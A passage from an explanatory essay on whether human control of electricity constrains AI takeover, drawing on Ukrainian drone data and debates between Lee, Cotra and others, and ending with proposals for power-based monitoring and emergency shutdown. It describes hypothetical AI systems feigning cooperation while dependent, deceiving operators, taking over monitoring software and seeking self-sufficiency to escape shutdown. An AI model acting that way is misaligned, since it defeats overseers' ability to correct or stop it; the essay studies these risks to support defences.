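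The United Nations reports casualties from short-range drones separately, but only for civilians. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), these drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October, or 19% of that month's civilian casualties. EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) reports 562 casualties from short-range drones in September. A local ceasefire, which the UN mission links to lower casualties in the Kherson region, may explain part of the drop.

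Endurance still matters because it determines which places a weapon can reach. Long-range missiles and drones, which can hit cities too far from the front for short-range drones, caused 55% of civilian casualties in October.

All this takes little energy. If each of the 800,000 hits took ten flights, and each flight used a 100 Wh battery, like the small drone in the earlier example, the total would be 800 MWh. A 1 GW power station produces that much in 48 minutes, and it costs $80,000 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Larger drones use much more, but the same power station could produce even a hundred times as much energy in a little over three days.

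Ukraine could evidently still charge its drones in October, when it didn't have enough electricity for its households. Russia had stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power system, and the Ukrainian authorities responded with rolling power cuts across the country. Ukraine nevertheless reported that its drones caused about 1,113 Russian casualties a day from 1 to 25 October, compared with 1,091 a day in September. This is only a rough test of how an electricity shortage affects drone use, because armies can run their own generators. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces also attributed October's rise in Russian losses to covert mobilisation in Russia.

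These figures show that a short running time doesn't prevent large harm when someone can keep sending fresh machines, but not that an AI could run such a campaign by itself. People build, deliver and launch the drones, and fly most of them. Ukraine's procurement agency ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, which took money, factories and suppliers. Lee's argument is much stronger when applied to an AI that would have to organise all of that than to the drones themselves.

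### Acting through people and existing equipment

An AI that gets people to do its physical work needs little energy beyond what its computing takes. The people use food and fuel that they would buy anyway. People still own the energy supply, but that gives little protection if they don't know what their work is for.

Readers raised this point in the comments on Lee's essay at Understanding AI. One noted that people already earn money at remote jobs and can use it to hire others in cities they never visit, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. Another pointed out that software already directs people in the physical world, for example by telling warehouse workers what to pack and drivers which road to take.

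Lee called these good examples but couldn't see how they would lead from traffic jams to control of the world. In his essay, he had argued that a serious plot needs people who will help for months or years and hide it from their families. An AI with no friends and no body would struggle to inspire that kind of loyalty.

Holden Karnofsky raises a harder objection in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He argues that AIs could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people. Even with roughly human abilities, they could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together.

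In reply, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build an army of robots. The AI would need a permit for its first large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers it hired would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Lee expects that the authorities would shut the project down long before it threatened the world.

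That is a reasonable answer to the idea of a secret robot army, but it depends on permits and suspicious employees and hardly at all on energy. A utility would probably supply the factory until someone told it to stop.

An AI could also misuse equipment that has its own power. A cybersecurity expert whom Lee asked for the most important recent attacks on physical infrastructure named three: a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, an attack that cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and the shutdown of an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. In the Ukrainian case, utility workers restored the power within hours by bypassing the computers, which supports Lee's view that people on site are a strong defence.

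Lee wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. There would then be 20 attacks a year instead of three in 15 years, and one like the Ukrainian attack might cut off power to two million people. Society could survive that, but the disruption would be serious. AI has become much better at hacking since 2023. Binder notes that the US government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

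### An industry that supplies its own power

Human control of energy would matter least in an economy where robots build and repair the power plants. Forethought considers such an economy important for AI takeover because many possible routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. The faster automated industry grows, the sooner an AI could overthrow humanity.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start later than rapid progress in AI. Once a company has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. In the meantime, AI would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could advise them as they worked. People would therefore build much of the infrastructure that later made their labour unnecessary.

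Lee's point about permits is much weaker here, because nobody would have to hide these factories. Ordinary companies would apply for the permits in their own names, officials would meet real chief executives, and the workers would know what they were making. The danger would come later, if the owners let AI systems run the factories and power plants and those systems acted against the owners.

Lee largely agrees. In the comments at Understanding AI, he said people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His solution is not to put AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure, though he acknowledged that people may lack the foresight and discipline for this.

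The slow growth of the energy supply gives people time to decide, since even in Binder's model electricity output takes years to double. During that time people could refuse the robots land, grid connections or fuel. Once the robots had built their own solar farms and could repair them, no outside supplier could cut off their power, and stopping them would take physical force.

The people who control the power supply may also not want to cut it off. Binder points out that a state with automated industry could build an arsenal without defence workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use it. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would give the state four times a rival's output. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to hold governments to account. A ruler who no longer needed citizens could use the machines against them, and would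 have good reason to keep the machines powered.

### Why a dependent system might cooperate

As long as an AI system depends on power that people supply, it has a reason to cooperate with them, whatever its goals are. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To reach that point, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power grid and data centres, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and turn them into new chips. If they killed everyone before they could do all this, they would destroy themselves as well.

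Solar panels and hydroelectric dams can keep producing electricity for a while with no one around, but parts of the grid would fail one after another, and so would the chips. The remaining electricity would help the AIs only if they already had enough robots to start repairs.

The reason to cooperate disappears once the AIs can supply their own energy, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence of what they will do later. Suppose a well-meaning system has a 99% chance of cooperating for a year, and a hostile but dependent one has a 95% chance. A year of cooperation then raises the odds that the system is well-meaning by only about 4%.

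Dependence on people also doesn't rule out a takeover. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly gain firm control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work. Dictators likewise rule the farmers and power-station workers they depend on.

One reply is that machines' dependence on humans gives people time and warning. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much time. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

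Their disagreement is mostly about robots. Lee thinks robot hands are still far worse than human ones and the machines break too easily. A prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days can't replace a body that works for decades. Even after someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He gives the example of a company whose delivery robots already worked well on a university campus six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

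Cotra suspects that robots lack good control software more than good bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* gives this view some support, since it reports that language models can already direct robots but are too slow to control them in quick, delicate work.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the workers in the world's chip factories vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also finds it hard to rule out that AI could skip conventional robots and invent tiny machines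 that copy themselves.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong. The growth in shipments in 2026 may be the start of that rise. But it is hard to judge from shipments how long the robots last or what they cost to repair, which Lee considers just as important.

Cotra proposes a more direct measure, the number of people needed to keep the world's AI systems running. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. If it started at 30 million and halved every year, it would reach 3,000 in about 13 years. By then, a small group of people who had switched sides or were acting under threat might be enough to keep a hostile AI supplied. Lee doubts that so few people would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile still had a task that only a person could do, someone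 would have to be there to do it.

Cotra wants researchers to map which jobs in power generation and chip-making people still do. Such a record would give years of warning if someone kept it up to date and governments acted on it. Machines' dependence on people is likely to shrink through ordinary business decisions, as each company automates its own plant to save money, so no single event would mark its end.

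Some readers of Understanding AI proposed keeping AI dependent on people by banning robots skilled enough to repair power lines and servers. An inspector can see what a robot's hands can do more easily than what its software will do. But the ban would have to hold worldwide, and people would lose a great deal of useful work that those robots could have done.

### Using the power supply to make AI safer

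Governments could also use the energy supply to monitor and restrain AI systems. Software can cross a border in seconds, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, so officials can find it and its owner can't easily move it.

The mildest measure is monitoring. A company applying for a very large grid connection would have to state who owned the site, who its main customers were and whether they would use it to train or run the most advanced models. An AI-safety or cybersecurity agency would check the answers, because a grid operator isn't qualified to judge how dangerous a model is. The company would report again if the use of the site changed.

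Utilities and governments already ask for some information of this kind. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's main electricity supplier, has a separate tariff for businesses that devote at least 50 kW to cryptocurrency computing. It applies different charges if a customer requested a connection for another purpose and it finds such computing there within five years. The European Union requires data centres with more than 500 kW of IT power to report their energy performance annually, but not what they compute.

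Governments could go further and make the power supply conditional on a safety review. A company that passed might be connected sooner or allowed to expand, while one that refused the review might have to wait. Grid queues last several years, so a faster connection would be a valuable reward. Singapore already chooses which new data centres may go ahead, and Ireland requires them to provide new generating capacity. Neither country does this because of dangerous AI, but governments could add a safety condition to the same kind of procedure.

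A government that wanted to use energy as a safety measure would have to cover private generation as well as the grid. Many AI companies are turning to on-site generators, so a condition that applied only to the grid would lose much of its value.

The strongest measure is to cut the power in an emergency. At the worst point of the Texas winter crisis of February 2021, grid operators disconnected about 10,500 MW of demand, more than eight times the IT power of Colossus 2. Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut off cryptocurrency miners when its grid was under strain. Hydro-Québec can cut its cryptocurrency customers' power to 5% of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year, with two hours' notice.

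Switching off a data centre is technically simple, but deciding to do it is much harder. Officials would need legal authority, evidence that the site was causing the danger, and a list of what else ran there, since the same building might serve hospitals, banks or telephone networks. Mistakenly shutting down a site that ran only AI would be fairly cheap. A day without power at a 1 GW site would waste about $21 million of the equipment's working life, which is little compared with the harm the shutdown is meant to prevent.

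Power controls are useful mainly because they can work when software controls fail. A system that had deceived its operators or taken over their monitoring software might still be unable to stop a technician from cutting its power with a manual switch. If software controls failed in one in ten emergencies, and power controls failed in half of those, both would fail in one in twenty. The benefit would shrink if the same computer network ran both kinds of control.

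The need to secure electricity, staff and repairs could also make a hostile system postpone its plans, which would give people more time to notice something wrong. But the threat of a shutdown would give the system a reason to become independent of outside support, so regulators would have to watch for both delayed plans and attempts at independence.

Even supporters of these measures admit that they are weak where dangerous capability needs little power, is spread across many places or is hidden. Running a model takes much less power than training it, and a thousand agents may use no more than many ordinary businesses do. Energy rules therefore work far better on the companies that train the largest models than on the much larger number of people who might misuse a finished one. The rules would do nothing about a single robot or a crate of small drones.

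The measures could also do harm. A government that knows who uses every large data centre could spy on its critics, favour friendly companies or cut off an opponent before an election. Strict time limits, written records and court review would reduce this risk, but could slow a decision that might have to be made within hours.
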